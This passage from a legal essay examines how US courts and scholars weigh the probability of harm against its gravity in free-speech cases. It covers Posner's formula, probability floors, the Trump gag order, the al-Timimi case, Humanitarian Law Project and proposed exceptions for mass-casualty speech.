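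Millett found both imminence and a "high likelihood" of harm, so her ruling does not show that a small chance of grave harm is enough. She assumed, without deciding, that the most demanding scrutiny applied and that the order required a "significant and imminent threat" to the trial. The trial judge had found as a fact that people whom Trump attacked in public received threats and harassment as a result. Election officials had received threats after he criticised them in 2020, and some had left their homes. The day after Trump posted "IF YOU GO AFTER ME, I'M COMING AFTER YOU!", one of his supporters telephoned the trial judge's chambers and threatened to kill her.

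Millett therefore had a record of similar speech followed by similar harm, which Hand had lacked in 1950 and Warren in 1979. She did not require proof that Trump's posts had frightened off a witness or directly caused particular threats. She cited Burger's remark that a judge's estimate of such effects must be speculative, although Burger made it in an opinion that struck down a gag order because the probability was too uncertain. Her use of the remark is more convincing where there is a pattern of past threats than it would be for an unprecedented danger.

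She then considered the alternatives. The trial judge had first tried a warning, which Trump ignored. Careful questioning of jurors could not bring back a witness who had decided not to testify. Moving the trial would not help because Trump's posts reached the whole country, and postponing it would reward him for the harmful speech.

Millett still found the order too broad, since it would have stopped Trump from calling a potential witness a liar in an argument that had nothing to do with the trial. She narrowed the ban on comments about witnesses to those about their possible part in the investigation or the trial. Trump could still criticise their books, interviews and political campaigns, because the "magnitude" and "likelihood" of the danger were lower there. She also removed the ban on attacking the Special Counsel, who led the prosecution. Statements about the Special Counsel's staff,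 other lawyers, court staff or their families would break the order only if the speaker intended to interfere materially with their work or knew that such interference was highly likely.

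## 1986 to 2019: Should judges multiply harm by probability in speech cases?

After *Brandenburg*, judges still weighed the gravity of a harm against its probability when they decided whether to stop a newspaper or a litigant from speaking, but not when someone urged others to commit a crime. Legal scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether judges should multiply harm by probability in incitement cases too.

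### Posner's version of the formula

In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic study of law, rewrote Hand's formula in an article called "Free Speech in an Economic Perspective". Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, goes through it term by term. A court should uphold a restriction on speech if

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)ⁿ.

P is the probability that the speech will cause harm and L is the size of the harm, so P × L is the expected harm. On the left, Posner splits the burden of the restriction, which earlier examples called C, into V and E. V is the social value of the suppressed speech, and E is the loss from legal errors in enforcing the restriction. The rest of the formula discounts the harm for delay. The number of years (or other periods) before the harm occurs is n, and i is the rate at which people value the future less than the present.

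To find V, a judge estimates what the speech is worth and how much of it the restriction would stop. Posner compared a restriction to a tax, which reduces sales most when buyers can easily switch to something else. He thought restrictions could easily reduce political information for the same reason. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people gain little by informing themselves as voters and follow politics mainly as entertainment. If political news became harder to get, many would switch to other entertainment, and the public would lose the benefit of their knowledge. Buyers of advertised goods or pornography get most of the benefit themselves, so regulation reduces that speech less. V also rises with the size of the audience and the territory covered, and is higher when a rule singles out one viewpoint.

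Hand's formula had no term like E. Posner included it partly because he doubted that judges are impartial about speech that attacks the government they belong to. He also thought courts' methods of taking evidence "seem pretty hopeless" for settling hard questions of political or scientific truth. Hammer suggests that a large E may explain why the law protects even speech that few people value.

Posner also disagreed with Hand about delay. Hand thought a later harm should count for less only if it was less likely, which is Posner's formula with i set to zero. Posner thought delay could lower P, because it leaves time for rebuttal and other precautions, but he also discounted the harm simply for being in the future.

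In the earlier example, a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm has a 0.1% chance of happening, and a restriction that would prevent it would do a total of 50 units of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is 100 units. With a discount rate of 3% a year, that falls to about 74 units if the disaster is ten years away, and to about 23 units if it is fifty years away. The restriction passes if the disaster is less than about 23 years away. With a rate of 1%, it passes if the disaster is less than almost 70 years away. The First Amendment does not specify which rate a judge should use.

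The discount is much weaker than an imminence requirement, because a large enough harm outweighs any delay. If the disaster would do 10 million units of harm, the restriction passes at the 3% discount rate even when the disaster is 179 years away. *Brandenburg* protects a speaker who calls for violence next year, no matter how many people might die.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in fifty years counts for less than a quarter of a death today. It is doubtful that anyone should discount deaths this way. People often prefer to have goods sooner, which is one reason they pay interest on loans, but that preference is about their own consumption.

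Hammer noticed that when the expected harm is large, a blanket ban and a narrow rule may both satisfy the formula's inequality, so a judge has no reason to insist on the narrow one. Posner's later version, which Price (2009) quotes with some amusement in *Free speech by the numbers* from a 2002 essay collection, addresses this by making regulation stricter until the added enforcement costs and lost speech from one more step would equal the discounted harm it prevents. But Posner also counted the offensiveness of the speech as a harm, which would make it easier to suppress the opinions "that we loathe", as Holmes called them in *Abrams*.

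### Objections to the arithmetic

Hammer accepted that free speech sometimes conflicts with other things people value and that judges have to choose, but he complained that the formula gives them little help. He wrote that saying a restriction is justified when its benefits exceed its harms is not very different from telling a judge to make the correct decision. The hard part is finding the numbers, and no formula can make that objective. He thought economics could still help judges list the factors they should consider, provided they did not expect it to produce the answer.

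Posner's treatment of P raises a different problem. He argued that speech is more likely to cause harm when it is emotional, when the speaker means it to have an effect, when it appeals to the listeners' self-interest and when political institutions are unstable. Hammer pointed out that this describes the great civil rights speeches of the 1950s and 1960s, whose speakers demanded immediate action, moved their audiences and alarmed people who feared disorder. If speech lost protection because it was effective, the law would mostly protect speech that had little effect.

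*Brandenburg* is still partly open to this objection, since its test also depends on whether the speech is likely to succeed. *On "Clear and Present Danger"* traces the tension to Holmes's dissent in *Abrams*. Holmes wanted ideas to compete for acceptance, but when the harm would come from people accepting an idea, his danger test lets the government intervene just as the idea begins to win acceptance. The *Brandenburg* test limits this problem to speakers who are trying to bring about an imminent crime, while under Posner's formula it could affect anyone whose speech might eventually do harm.

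Other critics rejected the weighing altogether. *Reply to Posner* objects that cost-benefit reasoning turns judges into legislators who decide policy while claiming to apply the Constitution. Its example is a decision that let Fort Lauderdale ban begging on its beach partly because begging hurt tourism, even though begging was protected speech. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Hammer quotes, argued that a government may not limit speech merely because it would improve the general welfare. He would weigh the right to speak only against rights that other people hold as individuals.

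Dworkin's argument easily resolves the case of the tourists. It is less effective when the harm is a catastrophe, because each person who would be killed has an individual claim to protection. Dworkin would still have to decide how probable a death must be before that claim can override someone else's right to speak.

### Cole's reply to Posner after 2001

Posner returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), he weighed civil liberties against the danger of terrorism and argued that a Constitution that does not bend under such threats will break. He concluded that the Constitution allowed nearly all the measures the Bush administration had taken and some that went further, including a ban on Islamic extremist rhetoric and criminal penalties for newspapers that publish classified information.

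In a review of the book, *The Poverty of Posner's Pragmatism*, the law professor David Cole (2007) argued that the values on each side of Posner's balance are almost entirely indeterminate, and that rights nearly always lose when weighed against a catastrophic attack. For example, Posner defended a programme in which computers would screen every phone call and email in the country for suspicious words. He thought it would intrude little on privacy and might prevent a disaster. Cole thought it would frighten people out of saying things the government might dislike, and would produce too many false leads to be useful for catching terrorists, but neither had figures that could settle the matter.

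Hand's inequality supports Cole's second point. When the gravity of the harm (G) is very large, the result depends almost entirely on its probability (P), which nobody knows. A judge who wants to approve a restriction on speech can always pick a P that sounds modest but is high enough to justify the restriction.

Cole himself saw a constitution as a precommitment, in which people bind themselves in advance because they know that fear will later affect their judgment. He cited the internment of Japanese Americans and the prosecutions of antiwar speakers in the First World War as decisions the country came to regret. If judges reopen the balance in every emergency, they weigh the interests when they are least able to do it well.

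He also quoted Posner against himself. In a 2004 book, Posner had opposed letting judges authorise torture, even to find a ticking bomb. Once the law allowed torture to save thousands of lives, he reasoned, people would ask about saving hundreds, and then tens. They would end up approving it whenever the benefits seemed to outweigh the harms, and the harms would often be less tangible. Cole applied this argument to lesser forms of coercion. It applies at least as well to restrictions on speech, because people can easily picture a possible massacre but can't identify the articles that frightened writers decided not to publish.

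Even so, a precommitment is less reliable in situations its makers did not have in mind. In the cases Cole cites, governments exaggerated dangers, so those cases support a firm rule to guard against exaggeration. They provide less guidance about a danger that is real, larger than any before it, and unlikely.

### Masur's defence of a probability floor

Masur gave an argument for the Supreme Court's approach that an economist could accept. In his account, when speech threatens security, the Court first asks whether the harm is likely enough to count, rather than simply multiplying harm by probability. If the harm is too unlikely, the Court treats the expected harm as zero. This describes *Brandenburg* and the Pentagon Papers case well, but *Dennis* badly, because Vinson adopted a formula with no minimum probability.

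A probability floor looks irrational if the probabilities are accurate, because it makes a judge reject some restrictions that would do more good than harm. Masur defends it as a correction for probabilities that are systematically too high. He gives two causes, which make each other worse. First, the government, which wants the restriction, knows far more about the danger than the speaker does. Second, judges, like other people without training in risk, overestimate dangers that are very unlikely but emotionally vivid.

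The earlier cases contain examples of both. In *The Progressive*'s case, officials decided which facts about the hydrogen bomb were secret, and Warren's opinion refusing to lift his ban was classified, so the magazine's editors could not read it. In *Dennis*, Frankfurter relied on the FBI's figure for the Party's membership. An official who chooses what a judge sees has an incentive to choose the most alarming material, and a defendant who lacks the rest of the file cannot use it to lower the judge's estimate of the danger.

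Suppose publishing an article would create a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would do 10 million units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, so a ban that would itself do 50 units of harm should fail. But suppose the judge, after reading frightening affidavits, estimates the chance at one in 10,000. The expected harm then appears to be 1,000 units, and the ban passes. If the judge must also find a probability of at least 10%, the ban fails despite the mistake, because even the inflated estimate is only a thousandth of that.

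The correction depends on judges being somewhat honest. A judge who is frightened enough, or who wants a particular result, can declare the danger likely, as Hand did in 1950 and Warren did in 1979, both on thin evidence. But if a judge has to find that a harm is likely, an appeals court can test that finding against the evidence much more easily than it could show that an estimate of one in 10,000 should have been one in a million.

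### Probability neglect

Psychology supports the claim that people overrate vivid dangers. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) writes that when emotions are strong, people tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He uses this to explain why people worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger risks in ordinary life. He adds that legal systems respond to the same feelings and so produce regulation that may be unjustified or even counterproductive.

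If a judge ignores probability entirely, Hand's inequality becomes C < G instead of C < P × G, and the government wins whenever the harm is grave. Warren came close to ignoring probability when he compared the two possible mistakes only by their size.

The mistake matters most at low probabilities, where a floor applies. A judge who confuses a 60% danger with a 90% one gets the expected harm wrong by half, but confusing one in a thousand with one in a million makes it wrong by a factor of a thousand, though both may seem like the same small but frightening possibility.

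However, neglect of probability doesn't always favour the censor, because people can also treat a small chance as no chance at all, especially when the feared event has never happened. A probability floor protects against panic, but it can't correct complacency, because it requires judges to disregard any chance below the floor.

Sunstein also argues that public fear is itself a harm, with "ripple effects" of its own, so a government should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits outweigh the costs. He was writing about the response to terrorism in general. Applied to speech, his argument would let a government count public alarm at an unpopular group as one more reason to silence it. Brandeis had insisted in *Whitney* that fear alone could not justify suppressing speech.

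### Whether the *Brandenburg* rule passes its own cost-benefit test

Sunstein usually defends cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies apply to rules on pollution or workplace safety, so he found it puzzling that speech law does not use it. *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (Sunstein 2016), a draft that he published in 2019, examined three defences of the *Brandenburg* test.

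One defence of the test is that nobody can put numbers on the costs and benefits of speech. Sunstein agreed that this is a serious difficulty but did not think it justified the test, because people can weigh them informally, as Hand did in 1950.

Sunstein was more persuaded by the argument that the institutions doing the weighing are biased. Officials have reason to overstate the harm from speech that criticises them. This is close to Posner's reason for including E and to Masur's reason for a floor. But Sunstein replied that better safeguards could make the weighing more accurate and less biased, which would weaken the argument for the test.

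He thought the best defence of the test was that the speech it protects "has not, in practice, turned out to be especially harmful", as the published version of *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?* puts it. If so, letting officials weigh each case would prevent little harm and would do some damage through bias and error. A fixed rule can then produce better results overall than case-by-case judgment, even though the rule is sometimes wrong.

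Unlike Cole, Sunstein makes the rule depend on what happens in the world. He judged that this defence was probably correct for the United States from 1960 until 2001. In the draft he wrote that it "may continue to be correct", although terrorist recruitment raised legitimate doubts. The published abstract omits that statement and adds certain kinds of "fake news" to the doubtful cases. *Sunstein & Posner Moving Censorship from "Off the Wall" to "On the Wall"* (Blackman, 2015) quotes a November 2015 newspaper column in which Sunstein had asked whether the value of extreme speech might be "dwarfed by the cost" if it created a genuine risk of many deaths, and a risk can be genuine even when the harm is well short of likely.

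The good record from 1960 to 2001 is decent evidence about ordinary harms such as riots and assaults. If protected speech had often caused them, somebody would have noticed. (*Brandenburg* itself only dates from 1969, so for the first nine years the evidence concerns the weaker protection of *Yates* and *Noto*.)

A 41-year record without a catastrophe from protected speech is poor evidence about rare catastrophes. If such speech had created a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, independently of the year before, there would still have been a 96% chance of seeing none in 41 years. Even with a 1% yearly chance, there would have been none about two times in three. The record makes a yearly chance above roughly 7% hard to believe, but we cannot use it to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. For a large enough disaster, the case for a restriction depends on that difference.

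The record also reflects the technology of its time. A speaker in 1975 had to persuade people who had limited means of doing damage. If the same words could now help a few people kill far more than they could have then, judges who relied on that record would underestimate the harm of protecting those words.

### What a floor costs when the harm is enormous

A probability floor does limited damage when harms are of ordinary size. With a floor of 10%, a judge who disregards a possible harm of 1,000 units ignores at most 100 units of expected harm. If the possible harm is 10 million units, the judge could ignore almost a million, and this amount grows with the size of the disaster. The judge would also treat a 9% chance and an 11% chance of such a disaster in opposite ways, although the two dangers are nearly equally serious.

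Vermeule (2007), in *A New Deal for Civil Liberties*, argues that anyone who shares Sunstein's premises should require all civil liberties to pass a cost-benefit analysis. He calls the criminal law's requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt a "precautionary principle" against convicting the innocent, and considers it highly suspect because it guards against one kind of mistake at the expense of another. A probability floor protects speakers in much the same way. *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016) finds this fault on both sides of the national security debate. Supporters of surveillance take every precaution against attacks, opponents take every precaution against losses of privacy, and each side considers only part of the risk.

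A floor concerns how likely the future harm must be, while a standard of proof concerns how sure a judge must be about the facts. It is possible to prove beyond any doubt that a revolver with one round in its six chambers has a one-in-six chance of firing. Courts might therefore give up the floor but still require the government to prove a small risk of catastrophe by excellent evidence before acting on it. That would answer some of the worry about exaggeration while still letting judges consider the size of the disaster.

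Collins (2018) argues in *And Yet It Moves* that a First Amendment that allowed no real risk would be a contradiction and, in practice, "a formula for suppression". He thinks censorship grows out of governments' tendency to be certain that their cause is good but uncertain how large the threat is. He relies on Holmes's remark that the Constitution is an experiment, and accepts that the experiment can fail.

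That argument is persuasive when a failure teaches something. The country survived the publication of the Pentagon Papers and could see afterwards that the government had exaggerated the danger. Nobody learns from a catastrophe that leaves no one able to correct the mistake, so the case for tolerating risk weakens as harms become harder to reverse. Collins allows restrictions when the harm is "real, substantial, and imminent", but that standard offers no protection against harm that is unlikely and irreversible.

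Multiplying harm by probability without requiring a minimum probability also has a drawback, because people can easily invent enormous harms. Suppose a court hears 1,000 claims that some piece of speech could cause a disaster of 10 million units of harm, and suppressing each piece does 50 units of harm, or 50,000 in all. In 999 of the cases, the true chance of disaster is one in a million, so restricting all of that speech prevents about 10,000 units of expected harm. If the chance in the last case is 1%, restricting that speech prevents another 100,000 units, and a court that approved every restriction would do more good than harm. If the chance is only 0.1%, the last restriction prevents just 10,000 more, and the court would silence 999 nearly harmless speakers while preventing about 20,000 units of expected harm in total, less than the 50,000 its restrictions caused.

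So the value of the floor depends on how often a frightening claim is sound, which the judge cannot tell. Adding a generous allowance for error, as Posner did with E, doesn't solve this. If V is 50 and E is 200, a disaster of 10 million units still justifies a restriction at any probability above one in 40,000. A fixed allowance becomes negligible once the claimed harm is large enough, and a censor has some control over how much harm is claimed.

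### Whether better institutions could replace the floor

Since a floor exists to correct for bad estimates, better estimates would reduce the need for it. Masur's two causes suggest that improving the estimates would require giving someone other than the government access to the secret evidence, and giving the decision-maker a way to keep frightening descriptions from being used in place of probabilities.

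A court could let security-cleared lawyers and independent experts examine the government's file and argue against it. It could require officials to state a probability, identify each step between the speech and the disaster, and estimate how much a restriction would lower the risk. Vinson and Warren each combined the gravity of a final disaster with the probability of an earlier step, and a list of steps would have made that mistake easier to see. If every ban expired after a short time, the government would have to return with new evidence. A record of its earlier warnings would show whether officials usually exaggerate.

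These measures would work better for dangers that have occurred before. Judges who want to protect witnesses can look at what followed similar statements in the past, as Millett did when she reviewed the gag order on Trump. A disaster that has never occurred has no such record, so experts must rely on models and analogies. The experts with the best access may also share the government's assumptions. Even Hans Bethe seems to have misjudged what outsiders could work out about the hydrogen bomb, so Warren may have been right to doubt that a panel of experts would help.

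An accurate institution would also have to stay accurate when the public is frightened, which is when governments most want restrictions. Congress, the trial judge, the appeals court and the Supreme Court all considered the Communist Party between 1940 and 1951, but none produced a careful estimate of what it could do. Cole's precommitment is most useful in periods of public fear like this one. A government could try to bind itself to good procedures instead of a floor, but a judge can follow a procedure and still accept a bad estimate.

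The risk of keeping the probability floor depends partly on whether a danger comes with warning. If a threat grows gradually, a court can refuse a restriction when the probability is 1% and allow it later, once the evidence puts the probability above the floor, while most of the harm is still avoidable. But if the information that makes a disaster possible is dangerous as soon as somebody publishes it, a government that waits for the harm to become likely may never get a chance to prevent it.

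## 2001 to 2026: Terrorism and proposals for a mass-casualty exception

*New Threats, Old Problems* (Kantor 2008) describes how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American prosecutors began to charge people who might become terrorists instead of waiting for them to attack. "You may never know what you prevented", a senior Justice Department official said. Prosecutors took a particular interest in Muslim preachers because the FBI thought that an extremist imam could draw his followers towards violence. But a preacher does this by talking, and *Brandenburg* protects people who urge others to commit crimes unless the crime is imminent and likely.

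Some writers wanted courts to relax the test. Kantor quotes one who argued that it "was designed for the soapbox speaker", much as Justice Jackson had said of the clear and present danger test in 1951. That writer proposed that courts treat further attacks as imminent until terrorism disappeared from the world. The imminence requirement would then never protect anyone accused of encouraging terrorism. Kantor wanted courts to apply the requirement strictly, arguing that free speech most needs protection when the public is afraid.

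### What al-Timimi said

Ali al-Timimi, an American citizen, lectured at an Islamic centre he had helped found in Falls Church, Virginia. Some of the young men who attended had been playing paintball since 2000 to train for combat, and several had bought AK-47s or similar rifles. Al-Timimi did not join in. On 16 September 2001 he spoke to some of them at the home of Yong Kwon, one of the group's founders.

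Wynn (2026) describes the trial evidence in the appeal judgment in *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*. Al-Timimi had Kwon turn off the phones and told the men not to repeat what he said. He advised them to repent, leave the United States and join the mujahideen, and said it did not matter whether they fought Indians, Russians or Americans. He also told them that all Muslims had a duty to defend Afghanistan. This was three weeks before the American bombing began. He recommended training at camps in Pakistan run by Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group whose militant wing was fighting in Kashmir. Randall Royer, who was in the room and had trained with the group, could help them get there.

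The men were "fired up" after he left. Kwon had paid his rent two days before because he had no plans to travel, but he now ordered coats suited to the climate at the camps. The next day he and another man, Mahmood Hasan, applied for visas. Al-Timimi had lunch with them on 19 September and told them to carry nothing suspicious and, if the police stopped them, to act scared and ask for their lawyers and their mothers.

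Several of the men trained at the camps, where they fired weapons including rocket-propelled grenades, but none went on to fight. Healy reports that four left after a few weeks, partly out of boredom, and that one sold mangoes in Pakistan before coming home. He also points out that the United States had not yet declared Lashkar-e-Taiba a terrorist organisation, so Americans could lawfully visit its camps.

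In April 2005 a jury convicted al-Timimi on ten counts, most of them for inducing others to commit crimes such as conspiring to levy war against the United States. His lawyers argued that the First Amendment protected everything he had said. The trial judge rejected that argument from the bench without writing an opinion, and sentenced him to life in prison plus seventy years. She called the sentence "very draconian" but thought the sentencing rules required it.

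The prosecutors had argued that the crimes were imminent because the men left for Pakistan as soon as they could. Healy answers that the listeners' speed is irrelevant. If a crime takes sixty days to prepare, other people have sixty days to argue against it and the police have sixty days to stop it, even if the listeners work without delay. He also rejects the argument that a speaker incites an imminent crime if the listeners immediately agree on a plan. People can form a conspiracy in minutes, so prosecutors could avoid *Brandenburg* in almost any case by charging the speaker with encouraging one.

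### Acquittal after twenty years

When Healy wrote in 2009, al-Timimi's appeal was still pending. It took another seventeen years, largely because of disputes over whether the government had secretly recorded relevant conversations. In 2020 the trial court let al-Timimi serve his sentence at home because of the pandemic. In July 2024 it vacated three of his convictions, including the one that carried the life sentence, because the Supreme Court had since found part of the statute behind them too vague. On 9 January 2026 three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, unanimously vacated the other seven and ordered the trial court to acquit him. The campaign group CAGE, which welcomed the result, reports in *US Court clears Dr Ali Tamimi of all Charges* (2026) that the government did not ask for a rehearing and that the trial court has entered the acquittal.

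Wynn, writing for the court, held that incitement must be intended and likely to produce lawless action "quite soon" and in a definite way. Al-Timimi had set no date, had not said which camp the men should attend, and had named three possible enemies. Wynn contrasted him with an animal rights group that had emailed its supporters asking them to join an unlawful online protest at a fixed time and linking to the tools they would need. An appeals court had upheld convictions in that case, although it also thought that a three-week gap between speech and crime was too long for incitement.

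Al-Timimi's listeners were applying for visas within a day, so the decision seems to depend more on how vague his speech was than on how long they took to act. Wynn described the speech as encouraging a general kind of crime "at some point in the near future".

The prosecutors also relied on the law of solicitation (intentionally encouraging a crime) and of aiding and abetting (helping someone commit one). Neither requires imminence, but both require the speaker to intend a particular unlawful act. The government compared al-Timimi to Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric convicted in the 1990s, who had told a follower to shoot the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, during a planned visit to the United States. Wynn replied that Rahman had asked for a specific killing, while al-Timimi had only given general encouragement.

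This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Al-Timimi named an organisation, identified someone who could get the men into it, and advised two of them on how to travel there without attracting attention. Another judge might have called that help. Wynn conceded that judges have to draw imperfect lines between advocacy and conspiracy.

He did not ask how many people the men might have killed, as Hand's formula would have required. *Brandenburg* therefore survived a case about support for America's enemies, brought at a time of great public fear, but it helped al-Timimi little. Chief Justice Burger had reasoned in *Nebraska Press* that criminal penalties normally take effect only after a defendant's appeals, but al-Timimi spent two decades in prison or confined to his home before an appeals court ruled on his speech.

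### Teaching international law to a terrorist group

A 1996 federal law gave prosecutors another way to prosecute speech connected with terrorism. The law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. Support includes money, weapons, training and expert advice, even when the training or advice is on peaceful subjects.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human rights organisation and several other plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to rule that they could teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition bodies such as the United Nations. David Cole, the critic of Posner's balancing, argued their case. The Court ruled against them, six to three.

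Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the plaintiffs that the law restricted their speech because of its content, and said it had to meet a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny. He still upheld the law, reasoning that peaceful help could free a terrorist group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. The PKK might also use negotiations to buy time while it prepared new attacks, he wrote. He did not require proof that a particular lesson would lead to an attack, and he did not apply the *Brandenburg* test.

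Roberts said that judges must decide for themselves what the First Amendment means, but he deferred to the government on the facts. Congress had found that "any contribution" to a foreign terrorist group helps it commit crimes, and the State Department agreed. He wrote that a government trying to prevent harm in national security and foreign affairs need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its conclusions.

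Roberts's reasoning resembles *Gitlow* more than *Dennis*. In *Gitlow*, Sanford let a legislature decide that a whole class of speech was dangerous. Roberts likewise did not estimate how much a lesson in petitioning the United Nations would raise the chance of an attack. Burger had refused in *Landmark* to let a legislative finding settle such questions. Roberts's ruling also fits poorly with Masur's account, published three years earlier, in which the Court requires a minimum probability of harm.

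Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. He noted that *Brandenburg* protects even people who advocate crime, and these plaintiffs wanted to teach lawful methods. A group that receives money for food can spend its own money on weapons, but he saw no obvious way for it to use a lesson in petitioning to support violence. He also thought the argument about legitimacy had no natural limit, because independent praise can make a group look legitimate too.

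Breyer would have read the statute to punish such speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would assist the group's terrorism. A speaker would know this if he was aware of a "significant likelihood" that his speech would do so. This reading would have restored a requirement of minimum probability, though not of imminence.

The majority read the law to cover only speech made to a designated group, under its direction, or in coordination with it, and only if the speaker knows of the designation or of the group's terrorism. Anyone may still independently praise the PKK or campaign for its aims. Roberts added that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could constitutionally ban independent speech, even if such speech helped terrorists, or extend the same ban to domestic groups. The law would probably not have covered Al-Timimi's speech, because he advised his own circle with no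 sign of direction from Lashkar-e-Taiba, which had not yet been designated.

### Persuading people and equipping them

The difference between criminal advocacy and crime-facilitating speech matters more as the possible harm grows. Criminal advocacy is meant to persuade people to commit a crime. Crime-facilitating speech gives them information they can use to commit one, whether or not it urges them to. Healy notes that one speaker can do both, by encouraging a friend to rob a bank and telling him the combination to the safe.

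The usual reasons for requiring imminence apply mainly to advocacy. If a speaker urges a friend to rob a safe and gives him the combination, someone may talk the friend out of the robbery, but the combination will still work. He can use it next year or pass it to someone who is already willing to commit the robbery.

The Supreme Court has never decided how much protection crime-facilitating speech should get. In 2002 Justice John Paul Stevens warned against treating speech with a teaching function as "mere 'advocacy'", but he was writing only for himself. Most lower courts that have considered instructions for committing crimes have not applied *Brandenburg*. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for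 the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, so the case is a weaker guide to how courts should treat an author who hopes that nobody will misuse a book. Green cites the decision as an example of a court avoiding an imminence requirement that did not suit the danger.

In a 2005 article that Healy summarises, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that courts should usually protect such speech because most of it has good uses as well as bad ones. A book on explosives can help a bomber, but it can also help an engineer demolish a building. An article on gaps in airport security can help a terrorist evade the guards, but it can also lead the public to demand better guards.

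Volokh would allow restrictions when a speaker tells a few people something he knows they are likely to use for a crime, or when published information has virtually no lawful use. He would also allow them when information could help somebody cause a catastrophe, for example with a nuclear or biological weapon.

The last exception depends on how serious the harm is, which Volokh otherwise wanted judges to ignore. He thought that speakers could not predict how serious a judge would consider a harm, that no clear line separates serious harms from the rest, and that later judges would gradually lower any line that earlier judges drew. He also accepted that free speech sometimes leads to deaths.

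He made an exception for attacks that could kill tens of thousands of people because he thought they were so far outside normal experience that courts could easily identify them. A judge who let the government suppress a recipe for a biological weapon would not be tempted to do the same with a book on picking locks.

Hand's formula weighs the gravity of any harm, while Volokh's exception applies only when the harm is enormous. But Healy's summary of the exception does not specify how probable the attack must be. If any increase in probability is enough, the exception could allow restrictions that Hand's formula would reject because the added risk is too small.

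### Healy's lower threshold

Healy deals only with criminal advocacy, not with information, which was Volokh's subject. He argues that *Brandenburg* is best understood as strict scrutiny applied once to a whole category of speech, so that judges need not repeat the balancing in each case. On this reading, the test includes the word "likely" because the government's interest in preventing crime is compelling only if the speech is likely to cause a crime.

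The imminence requirement follows from the government's duty to use the least restrictive means. If the crime is more than several days away, the police can intervene and other speakers can reply. Most listeners will also have had time to reconsider and may have lost their enthusiasm. Healy admits that these alternatives sometimes fail, but says that bans on speech do too. He adds that judges predict distant events badly and tend to overestimate the influence of speakers they dislike.

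He rejects a sliding scale on which the required probability falls steadily as the harm becomes graver, because it would give judges too much discretion and speakers too little warning, and each crime might get its own standard. Yet he finds the ordinary test implausible for someone who urges a nuclear attack. He asks whether the government has a compelling interest in preventing "even a slight chance" of one, and whether anyone would rely on counterspeech and police work to stop an attack planned for two weeks away.

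For extraordinary harms, Healy would therefore let the government prohibit advocacy if there is a "reasonable chance" that it will cause the harm within the foreseeable future, which he puts at about a year. He would protect a man on a street corner with a sign calling for a nuclear attack on the United States, but probably not a retired general who urges disaffected munitions officers with access to chemical weapons to set them off in New York.

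He does not give a percentage for a reasonable chance, but he compares the possible standards with those for police powers. For ordinary crimes he borrows probable cause, which the police need to make an arrest. He uses "reasonable chance" for the weaker standard of reasonable suspicion, which lets them stop and frisk somebody. He had rejected that standard as too weak for ordinary advocacy.

In effect, the exception lowers the probability floor for one class of harms but does not remove it. Suppose a speech creates a 5% chance of a disaster within the year that would do 10 million units of harm. *Brandenburg* would protect the speech, while a judge applying Healy's exception might not. If the chance is 0.1%, the judge would probably have to protect the speech, even though the expected harm is 10,000 units and a ban would do only 50 units of harm.

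That stopping point is hard to derive from his own argument. If the size of a nuclear attack justifies acting on a slight chance, it is unclear why the government should have to wait for a reasonable chance. His better reason for stopping there is that officials could abuse the power to punish speech that poses only a remote risk, as he thinks they did in the 1950s.

Healy expects the exception to stay small, because people who urge a catastrophe seldom create a reasonable chance of one within a year. He thinks instructions for building a nuclear or biological weapon are much more likely to do so. Most of the danger therefore comes from instructions, which he leaves to Volokh, and his exception matters least for the advocacy he discusses.

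### Would the exception have kept out *Dennis*?

Both men assume that judges can recognise an extraordinary harm and will not extend the category to lesser harms. But the judges in *Dennis* also believed they faced an extraordinary harm, and a violent revolution could kill tens of thousands of people.

Healy argues that the Communist leaders would have won even under his looser test. They had organised a party to teach a doctrine that might lead to a revolt at some indefinite date, and nobody could foresee one within a year. He concedes that there may have been a reasonable chance they would eventually attempt one, but he doubts that an attempt by so weak a party would have been an extraordinary harm. He thus avoids Vinson's mistake of combining the probability of an attempt with the gravity of a successful revolt.

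However, Healy was judging the Party nearly sixty years later. In 1950, Hand thought that any border skirmish could start a war with the Soviet Union and that the Party would strike when it saw an opening, so he could easily have concluded that there was a reasonable chance of a revolt within the year.

The one-year limit would still have helped the defendants a little. The government would have had to explain why a revolt might come in the next year, and an appeals court could have compared that explanation with the evidence, of which Douglas found none. But the limit helps only if judges insist on evidence. Healy's exception does not specify who must prove the danger or how strong the proof must be, and a year after he published it, the Court deferred to the government's predictions in *Humanitarian Law Project*. A court that combined his threshold with that deference could have affirmed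 the convictions in *Dennis*.

There is also some sign that the category would grow. Volokh described attacks that could kill tens of thousands of people. When Healy adopted the idea four years later, he included enormous destruction of property and "major disruption to the economy". A general strike could cause such disruption, and Jacob Abrams went to prison in 1919 partly for calling for one. Healy would also apply his standard to advocacy of crimes against a war effort, such as mass strikes and draft resistance, where it threatened extraordinary harm. Volokh had warned that judges would lower any threshold based on gravity, and Healy lowered it even though he wanted strong protection for speech.

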